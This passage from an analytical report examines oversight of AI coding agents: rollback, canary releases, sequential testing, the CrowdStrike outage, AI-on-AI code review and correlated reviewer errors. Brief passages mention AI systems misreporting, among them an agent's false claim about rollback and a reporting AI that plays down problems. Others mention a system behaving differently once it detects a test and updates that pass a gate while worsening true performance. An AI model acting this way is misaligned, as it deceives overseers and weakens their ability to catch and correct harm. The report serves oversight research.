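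Changes to stored data can make rollback impossible even sooner. If a new version converts customer records to a format that the old version can't read, restoring the old code will break the service. The company can avoid this by keeping the records in both formats until it is confident in the new version.

When it can't go back, it has to write and review a fresh fix, often under pressure.

### Changes to the monitoring

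The value of rollback depends on someone noticing the harm, so a change that makes harm harder to notice weakens rollback for every other change. Suppose the agent renames a field in the payment logs while tidying up, and the monitor that looks for duplicate charges can no longer read it. The alerts stop, just as they would if there were no duplicate charges.

If this cuts d from 0.7 to 0.1, the value per proposal falls from 0.3585 to about −0.29. The company loses most of the benefit of rollback without changing its backups or how it restores them. It also can't count on rollback to correct the renaming, because the monitor that should reveal the mistake is the one that stopped working.

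Changes to monitoring should therefore get stricter review than their size suggests. The company can run the old and new monitors side by side for a while, or create a duplicate charge on a test account to check that an alert appears. It can also compare its records with the bank's statements, which the company's agents can't alter.

An update to an AI that reports on the service, for example by summarising logs for the engineers, carries the same risk. If the update makes the AI leave out or play down problems, it will lower d without setting off any alarm. The risk is greatest when a system changes itself and then reports on the results, because one fault can both cause harm and keep that harm out of the report. The Replit agent's false statement about rollback shows that a report can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible.

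People don't always check code independently of its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers take passing tests as proof that code is correct. Harm that the tests miss may then go unnoticed until customers complain.

### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have tried to build rollback into agents themselves. *GoEX* (2024), an early proposal, would let an agent act before the user checks the result, with an undo function and limits on the damage the agent could do.

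*POLAR* (2026) describes two later designs. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records the actions taken so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts and shows them to the overseer, who can then see before approving a change whether there is a credible way to undo it.

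An agent's memory complicates the restore. If the company restores the files but not the agent's memory, the agent may carry on as though its edits were still there. If the company restores both, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and gives the agent a separate record of what it learned from earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also keeps general lessons but discards claims about files or settings that the restore has made false.

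Restoring an agent can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a bank transfer and is then restored to a checkpoint from just before it. The agent writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a second transfer. A reference number prevents this only if the company stores it outside the restored state and makes the agent reuse it.

In their main experiment, Sah and colleagues measured how often agents respond correctly when an outside service completes an action but its reply gets lost, as in the retry loop. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. On the tasks they could normally do, they recovered correctly from a lost reply only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again created duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

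Labels worked very well when the outside service recognised them, raising correct recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. But many services ignored them, and on five of the 12 tasks, retrying still created a duplicate every time. The main experiment used two small Llama models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger agents, but the commercial models that Sah and colleagues tested showed the same gap between normal work and recovery. The experiment tested recovering from a fault, not reversing a bad change. The two overlap, though, because a company reversing double charges could lose the reply confirming a refund and send the refund twice.

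Even a perfect restore often isn't enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the cause of failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

The agents also made poor use of warnings. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, these figures leave out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. They still suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the agent to decide when to roll back.

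### What revert rates measure

In software projects, a revert is a new change that cancels an earlier one. Researchers use reverts as a sign that people regretted accepting a change, and by this measure agents' code compares fairly well with people's.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that 11.5% of the human-written ones were reverted. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate. Developers choose which tasks to give each agent, so the differences may reflect the tasks as much as the code.

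Kraishan looked for commits with revert-style messages in the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrites without calling it a revert, and it could count the revert of a different change to the same file. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts individual commits and reports revert rates of 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people. Kraishan's rate for human code is seven times as high, so a revert rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

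A low revert rate is ambiguous even when the count is exact. Suppose two companies merge the same number of changes. At the first, 1.25% are harmful, and the company notices and reverts 80% of those. At the second, 5% are harmful, but the company notices and reverts only 20% of those. Both have a revert rate of 1%, yet the second has 16 times as many harmful changes still running. A company that improves its monitoring may see its revert rate rise while its losses fall. Frequent rollback can be a good sign, which would fit the link DORA found between rollback and team performance.

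Some researchers measure how long code lasts before anyone modifies it, which also captures quiet rewrites. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code and compared agents with people in several ways. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Long survival is also hard to interpret, because code can last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

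The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

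Despite this, the share of pull requests that were themselves reverts fell slightly. That share can fall just because the company merges more changes, and it doesn't measure the share of pull requests that were later reverted. He and colleagues estimate that as developers used more AI, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them. Bug fixes and new features both became more common in the following week, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They could not check how many known bugs the extra changes had caused because the data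 did not include the company's issue tracker.

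## What does releasing a change in stages add?

Staged deployment limits how many people a bad change reaches, instead of just limiting the harm through rollback once it has reached everyone. The payment company could send 5% of payments through the new retry loop, keep the old code for the rest, and compare the two before increasing the share.

The comparison gives the overseer evidence that wasn't available at approval. Nobody had run the loop against a real bank by then, so the reviewer could only predict what it would do. After the loop has run on 5% of payments for a day, the company has a record of what it did to thousands of them. The company can then reconsider the change while the other 95% still go through the old version.

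### How a trial release works

Engineers call the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the practice in detail. At the payment company, it would work like this:

1. The company sends a random 5% of payments through the new version.
2. It measures the same things for both versions over the same period, such as failed payments, response times and duplicate charges.
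3. If the new version does clearly worse, the company restores the old one. Otherwise it raises the share to, say, 25% and compares again before moving everyone.

Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because customers may behave differently on a Monday than at the weekend. A company releasing a change in stages also has to count errors separately for each version. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is just 1%, which can look like ordinary noise.

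Testing without real customers would be safer, but it is difficult for payments. Google points out that simulated traffic on a billing system could charge real cards. The company could connect the new code to a fake bank instead, but the test would not include the lost replies that occur with the real bank unless someone had thought to simulate them.

Some companies rely heavily on trial releases. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). CloudKitchens, a food-delivery kitchen company, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, presents them as a safeguard as AI writes more of the company's code. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

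### What the trial is worth

Let f be the share of payments in the trial and d the chance that the trial reveals a harmful change. If it does, the company suffers only the fraction f of the loss. If it doesn't, the change goes to everyone and causes the full loss. The average loss from an approved harmful change is therefore

L(d·f + 1 − d)

With f = 0.05 and d = 0.7, the loss falls from 40 to 13.4, and the value per proposal becomes

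0.9025 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 13.4 − 0.1 = 0.4005

That is about 0.80 better than the original −0.3975. It is also slightly better than the 0.3585 from rollback alone, but that comparison assumes the same d for both. A trial produces less data than a full release, so the company may be less likely to notice the fault.

The value depends much more on d than on f. Cutting the trial from 5% of payments to 1% adds only 0.03 to the value, while raising d from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.11. A smaller trial can also reduce the value, because covering fewer payments can lower d. If d fell to 0.6 when the trial was cut to 1%, the value would fall to about 0.32.

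### How many payments it takes

If a fault affects a share q of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 trial requests and a 95% chance in 30,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a fault takes about 3/q requests, where q is the fraction of requests it affects.

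Suppose the company handles 200,000 payments a day. A 5% trial reaches 30,000 payments in three days, and a 1% trial takes 15 days. If one payment in 10,000 leads to a double charge, either trial will cause three double charges on average. The smaller trial gives the company more time to react to the first one, but it doesn't reduce the number of double charges needed to expose the fault.

Even if the fault appears during the trial, the company may not notice it. The retry loop improves the most obvious measure, because some payments that used to end in an error now succeed on the second attempt. A double charge appears in the logs as two successful payments, so the company will find the problem only if someone has decided to count duplicates.

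Counting duplicate payments may not be enough either if the old version also produces some. Suppose one payment in 20,000 is already a duplicate because a customer pressed the button twice. Over 30,000 payments, the old version would produce 1.5 duplicates on average and the new one 4.5. If the company sets an alarm for five or more, the old version would trigger it about 2% of the time and the new version only 47% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault with the same rate of false alarms, the company would need about 120,000 payments, or 12 days of a 5% trial.

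### Checking the results early

A company would rather not wait 12 days if the evidence is clear after one. But an ordinary statistical test keeps a 5% false alarm rate only if the company looks at the results once, at a time it chose in advance. Each further look increases the risk of mistaking a random difference for a real one.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 trials at Netflix in which the two versions were identical. When they checked after every new pair of observations, one ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 trials and another in 57. Checking less often helps but still leaves many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates survey experiments, which have the same statistical problem, and finds a false alarm rate of about 35% when researchers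 check after every 10 respondents.

Sequential tests solve this problem. The company could keep a running score that starts at 1 and measures the evidence that duplicates have risen from 1 in 20,000 payments to 3 in 20,000. Each duplicate triples the score, and each normal payment lowers it by about 0.01%. If the duplicate rate hasn't changed, the score stays at 1 on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20.

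The company can therefore check the score after every payment and stop the trial when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Three duplicates in the first 2,000 payments would bring the score to about 22, so the company could stop within the first day. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) develops tests of this kind for online experiments, where people like to watch the results as they arrive.

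A sequential test usually needs more data to confirm a small difference than a single test at a well-chosen time, but it still detects large faults quickly. In two real trials at Netflix, the sequential test detected a rise in playback failures after 11 seconds and slower video starts after 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The sequential test also compares the whole range of waiting times, because the average can stay the same while the longest waits get longer.

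False alarms can undermine a trial system much as constant approval prompts undermine a reviewer. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks on every code and configuration change that enters the company's live systems. When the checks raised too many false alarms, engineers stopped investigating them.

Meta then measured how often each check was wrong and let engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. Meta reports that the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. KL and colleagues don't report how often the checks miss faults, which matters because a check can also raise fewer false alarms by catching fewer real faults.

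### What a trial can miss

A trial provides little evidence about very rare faults. A fault that affects one payment in a million has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 payments. Missing it may not matter if it causes one double charge, but it does if it leaks the whole customer database.

Some harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A customer may not discover a double charge until the monthly statement arrives. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, discuss memory leaks, in which a program gradually uses up a device's memory, so some devices crash within minutes and others after hours. They also simulate a change that looks better at first because its benefits arrive sooner, but is worse in total. A sequential test cannot correct for this, because it controls false alarms about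 the results so far and does not predict later results.

Harm can also build up over many releases. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, a series of 1% slowdowns can pass every trial. Keeping a few customers on a much older version would reveal the total slowdown, as a fixed baseline does in code review. A trial with the same short time limit as the gate would also pass the updates Moser and colleagues describe, each of which lowers the true score.

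A trial may leave out the people whom the change harms. If the company starts with its own staff or a single region, the trial may not include any payments through the bank that loses replies. A random sample avoids this bias but can still contain too few people from a small group. A bank that handles 0.1% of payments would account for about 30 of the 30,000 payments in the trial. If the new code failed on one in 100 of that bank's payments, the trial would have a 26% chance of including at least one failure.

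Other faults appear only at full scale. When a bank stops responding, the retry loop sends three requests for every payment instead of one. With 5% of payments on the new code, the bank gets 10% more requests. With all payments on it, the bank gets three times as many, which could keep it from recovering. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) discusses a similar problem in systems that recommend content. It advises including a stage that splits traffic evenly between the two versions and checking whether the measured effect changes as the new version's share grows.

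An overseer who relies on a trial assumes that the system will behave the same way afterwards. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently once the trial ends. A trial on real users is harder to recognise than a laboratory test, but the overseer should still monitor the system after the last stage.

### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The resulting crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

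The update contained new rules for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

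An automated validator had approved the rule because it was also written to expect 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company also relied on an earlier stress test and on four previous successful releases. None of those four releases had used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about a rule that did. An agent's long record of safe changes is similarly weak evidence about its next change if that change runs code that the earlier ones never reached.

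CrowdStrike already released its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the rules, which the company treated as data and sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks. An overseer who stages code but lets an agent change settings everywhere at once takes the same risk.

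Releasing in stages helps most with faults like this one, which was immediate, obvious and hard to undo. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

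CrowdStrike now releases rules to successively larger groups, waiting after each one, and lets customers decide when to accept them. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can stay on a particular version of the rules, and that the software can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. *One Year Later* doesn't report how many faulty updates the new stages have stopped.

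### Staged release of AI models

AI companies also release some models in stages, but they usually choose the first users instead of drawing them at random. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request.

The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The government would therefore oversee the release alongside the company. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order from the same month set out a voluntary system for companies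 to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before a broader release.

The loss formula fits these releases poorly because it assumes that a trial with 5% of users causes 5% of the harm. A single user could do enormous damage with a model that is good at breaking into computers, so who gets access first matters more than how many people do. Trusted partners can report what the model can do and where its safeguards fail, but they provide little evidence about what hostile users would do, so the company still has to predict how strangers will use it.

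For ordinary model updates, a random trial makes more sense, though the comparison can be harder than for code. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that a company retrains because conditions have changed. The data may still be shifting during the trial, and the new model may have learned from data that the shift corrupted. A fraud-detection model retrained during an unusual wave of attacks might do well while the wave lasts and badly afterwards.

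The company also needs to measure the right thing. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, and testing it with more users would not have corrected a measure that rewarded flattery.

### The cost of waiting

Drug trials are a familiar form of staged release. Researchers typically test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then up to several thousand. They often set rules in advance for stopping early, because checking the results repeatedly causes the same statistical problem as in software. Even a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only a 26% chance of including any case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

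These phases can take years, and patients the drug would help have to wait. For most software, the delay does much less harm. Suppose the retry loop had been a good change whose benefits would arrive evenly over 300 days. Holding it at 5% of payments for three days would lose about 1% of those benefits, or less than 0.01 per proposal.

The delay becomes a bigger problem when agents propose many changes. Google strongly advises running one trial at a time, because overlapping trials can distort each other's results. If each trial takes three days and agents produce 20 approved changes a day, each trial has to cover 60 changes. When a trial reveals a fault, an engineer has to find out which of the 60 caused it. Shorter trials would cover fewer changes but also miss more faults.

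Waiting does the most harm when a change fixes something urgent, such as a security hole that attackers are already using. Even then, the overseer can shorten the stages instead of skipping them. The CrowdStrike fault crashed machines so soon after they received the update that a first stage lasting a few minutes would probably have revealed it.

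## How should an overseer choose and combine these powers?

The payment company can use staged release and rollback together. In the examples that took them one at a time, a 5% trial revealed 70% of harmful changes, and rollback avoided or repaired 90% of the damage the company noticed. What the pair is worth depends mostly on the other 30% of harmful changes, which pass the trial and reach every customer. Let e be the chance that later monitoring catches a fault the trial missed. The average loss from an approved harmful change is then

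L × [0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9e)]

Suppose later monitoring catches 70% of the faults the trial missed, just as it would catch 70% of any others. The loss falls from 40 to 4.58, and the value per proposal is

0.9025 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 4.58 − 0.1 = 0.6651

Now suppose that the trial and the later monitoring use the same dashboard, which isn't set up to count duplicate charges. The monitoring then misses every fault that the trial misses, so e is zero. The loss is 12.14 and the value is 0.4383, only 0.04 more than the trial achieves without rollback.

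The miss rates of two checks multiply only if the checks fail independently. Two checks that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their failures are unrelated, and 30% if they miss the same faults. The company therefore gains more from a monitor that works differently, such as the comparison with the bank's statements, than from improving the dashboard. Raising e by ten percentage points adds about 0.03 to the value.

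Strong protection after release can also make review a waste of time. If the company merged every proposal unread, the value would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.58 = 0.721 in the independent case. This is higher than the 0.6651 with review, because the reviewer's time and false rejections now lose more value than review saves by preventing harm. With the shared blind spot, merging unread is worth only 0.343, and review is worth keeping. Before it drops review, the company needs to know how often its protections fail together as well as how often each one fails.

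### AI reviewers of AI-written code

Many companies add a second check by having an AI review what another AI wrote. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). About three quarters of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but can't catch faults the tool missed.

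Public projects show the same pattern. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it. Copilot mostly reviewed its own work, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's. Different products may run on the same model, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work.

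AI reviewers miss many faults even when they work carefully. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 agent-written patches to review, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but the nine combinations of model and effort setting still accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. Across all nine, the reviewers rejected correct patches 9% of the time.

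More effort helped every model, and even the most expensive one averaged only about nine cents per review. But for 32 of the wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so the miss rates may be too high. Two of the three researchers also belong to a project that uses this kind of AI review gate.

Suppose that the payment company adds an AI reviewer that misses 45% of harmful changes and rejects 9% of good ones, and merges only what both reviewers approve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake:

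Chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent.

| Reviewers | Correlation (ρ) | Harmful changes that get through | Value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | 60% | −0.40 |
| Human and AI, unrelated misses | 0 | 27% | 0.18 |
| Human and AI, some shared misses | 0.3 | 34% | 0.04 |
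| Human misses everything the AI misses | 0.74 | 45% | −0.18 |

The values exclude the cost of the AI review and assume that the two reviewers' false rejections are independent. The same AI reviewer can make the agent worth using or leave it losing money, depending on how much the two reviewers' misses overlap.

### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Engineers faced this problem long before coding agents. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares the results, hoping they won't all be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 24 of their versions failed at least some of the time, and failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Later work found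 that several versions can still be more reliable than one.

Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the harmful changes are fairly obvious, and each reviewer misses 30% of them. The other half are subtle, such as a missing payment label, and each reviewer misses 90% of those. Each reviewer then misses 60% overall. If two reviewers work separately, 45% of the harmful changes get past both, compared with the 36% that multiplying their average miss rates would suggest.

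Language models have similar training as well. When two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this agreement is more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but may share a larger fraction of them.

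Adding more AI reviewers therefore brings diminishing returns. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never all have been wrong on the same one.

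There is only weak evidence that choosing a reviewer from another developer helps. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another method it was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the similarity between the two. In the payment example, cutting ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the value by 0.05, while cutting the AI's miss rate from 45% to 35% would raise it by 0.13.

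A test on written work and code gives a slightly more hopeful result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts from Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those reviews plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. A program matched the review comments to the errors, and Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

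A reviewer might also favour its own code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests for this confused bias with quality, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer. *Style, Not Self* (2026) compares each model's choices with those of a neutral judge. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and no significant preference remained once the researchers made the style uniform. Shared misses look like the bigger problem, though choosing between two solutions is a different task from approving one.

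People and AI systems share some misses too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five comments from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a merge and 64.2% of those that got past review and were found afterwards. Its performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's internal code. The overlap in misses was greater in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, where testers were even less likely to refuse a dangerous command if the classifier had allowed it.

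A company can measure the overlap in its own reviews by planting known faults and counting how many get past both reviewers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no known answers. The company could ask two AI reviewers, in separate sessions, whether the retry loop can charge a customer twice and whether it never can. If both say yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both are wrong and consistently answer that the loop is safe, the check misses the error. On three of the datasets, it caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models' written answers shared, after a correction for their tendency to say yes.

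### Sorting changes by risk

So far, every change has had the same potential loss. In practice, a typo on a help page and a loop that handles every payment need different treatment. With the original reviewer and no protection after release, the value formula suggests three treatments:

- If a harmful change would cause a loss of less than about 7, merging unread is best, because review costs more than it saves.
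- Between about 7 and 27, review is worthwhile.
- Above about 27, this reviewer misses too much, and the company should reject the change unless it can add other protections.

Adding staged release and rollback raises the upper limit from 27 to about 230 if they fail independently, or to 88 if they share a blind spot. The increase is much smaller for changes that do immediate and permanent damage.

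Sorting changes by risk can be worth more than any improvement in the review itself. Suppose 90% of the agent's changes can do almost no damage and 10% can each cause a loss of 400, so the average is still 40. If the company merges the safe ones unread and rejects all the dangerous ones, the value per proposal is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with −0.40 when it reviews everything alike. But the value drops to 0.66 if the company mistakes one dangerous change in ten for a safe one, and to about −0.10 if it mistakes half of them. The agent that wrote a change therefore shouldn't have the final say on how risky it is.

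IT service management, the practice of running an organisation's computer systems, has long sorted changes into three types.

| Type of change | How approval works | At the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it | Renewing a security certificate |
| Normal | A reviewer or board assesses each change before it goes live | Adding the retry loop |
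| Emergency | A few people decide quickly, and a fuller review follows | Stopping double charges as they happen |

A standard change gets its review in advance, when there is time to do it properly. This suits an agent that performs the same routine task hundreds of times, as long as something other than the agent checks that each change follows the approved procedure. An emergency change gets much of its review afterwards, so being able to undo it matters more.

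The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

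The payment company could use such a plan for its fraud-detection model. The plan might allow retraining on newer data, with the same inputs, provided that each version catches at least 90% of the fraud in a fixed test and blocks no more than 1% of legitimate payments. People can't review the weights directly, so it makes sense for them to focus on the test, which also serves as a fixed baseline for whatever it measures.

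However, the plan is only as reliable as its test. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. An AI that proposes updates quickly could make 20 attempts in a day, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data. It also needs an expiry date because patterns of fraud change.

Many software teams have no such rules. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, no matter who wrote them. He said CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk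 changes without human review.

### Letting the agent ask

Sorting rules can't anticipate every risk, so an overseer may also want the agent to ask for help when it meets one the rules don't cover. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a setting in which, at each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

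| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can't intervene if the agent acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical.

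Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, whenever the agent does at least as well by acting as by asking, the human does no worse either. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a shared score Φ tracks both players' incentives. If one player changes its behaviour, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on what the other player does. The proof has three steps:

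1. When the agent switches from asking to acting, its own extra term stays the same, so its gain equals the rise in Φ.
2. The human's value changes by the same rise in Φ, plus any change in the human's extra term.
3. The "ask-burden" assumption is that this extra term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. The human therefore gains at least as much as the agent.

Suppose the agent gains 2 by acting alone. If this saves the engineer overseeing it an interruption worth 0.5, the engineer gains 2.5. But the engineer may learn something useful from being asked, such as what the agent is doing to the payment code. If the engineer instead misses out on information worth 3, they end up 1 worse off. The ask-burden assumption rules out this second case.

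The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The result is then trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. The hard part is building an agent whose incentives match the human's, and small mismatches can add up. If the agent's and the human's rewards can each differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human's loss when the agent chooses to act is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ.

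Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game in simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The model playing the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. The other model played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how tired or busy people would respond. The researchers also built the tasks around risks they already knew about. An agent that doesn't anticipate a lost reply from the bank has no reason to ask about the retry loop, so the overseer still needs a way to step in without being asked.

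Commercial agents sometimes stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and seeking approval or confirmation 11% of the time. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

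### How developers divide their attention

Developers spread their oversight over the whole task. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four forms of oversight work:

- **Control in advance:** setting an agent's permissions and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete.
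- **Planning together:** agreeing on an approach and splitting the task into small parts before the agent writes code.
- **Monitoring:** watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** reading, testing and correcting the result.

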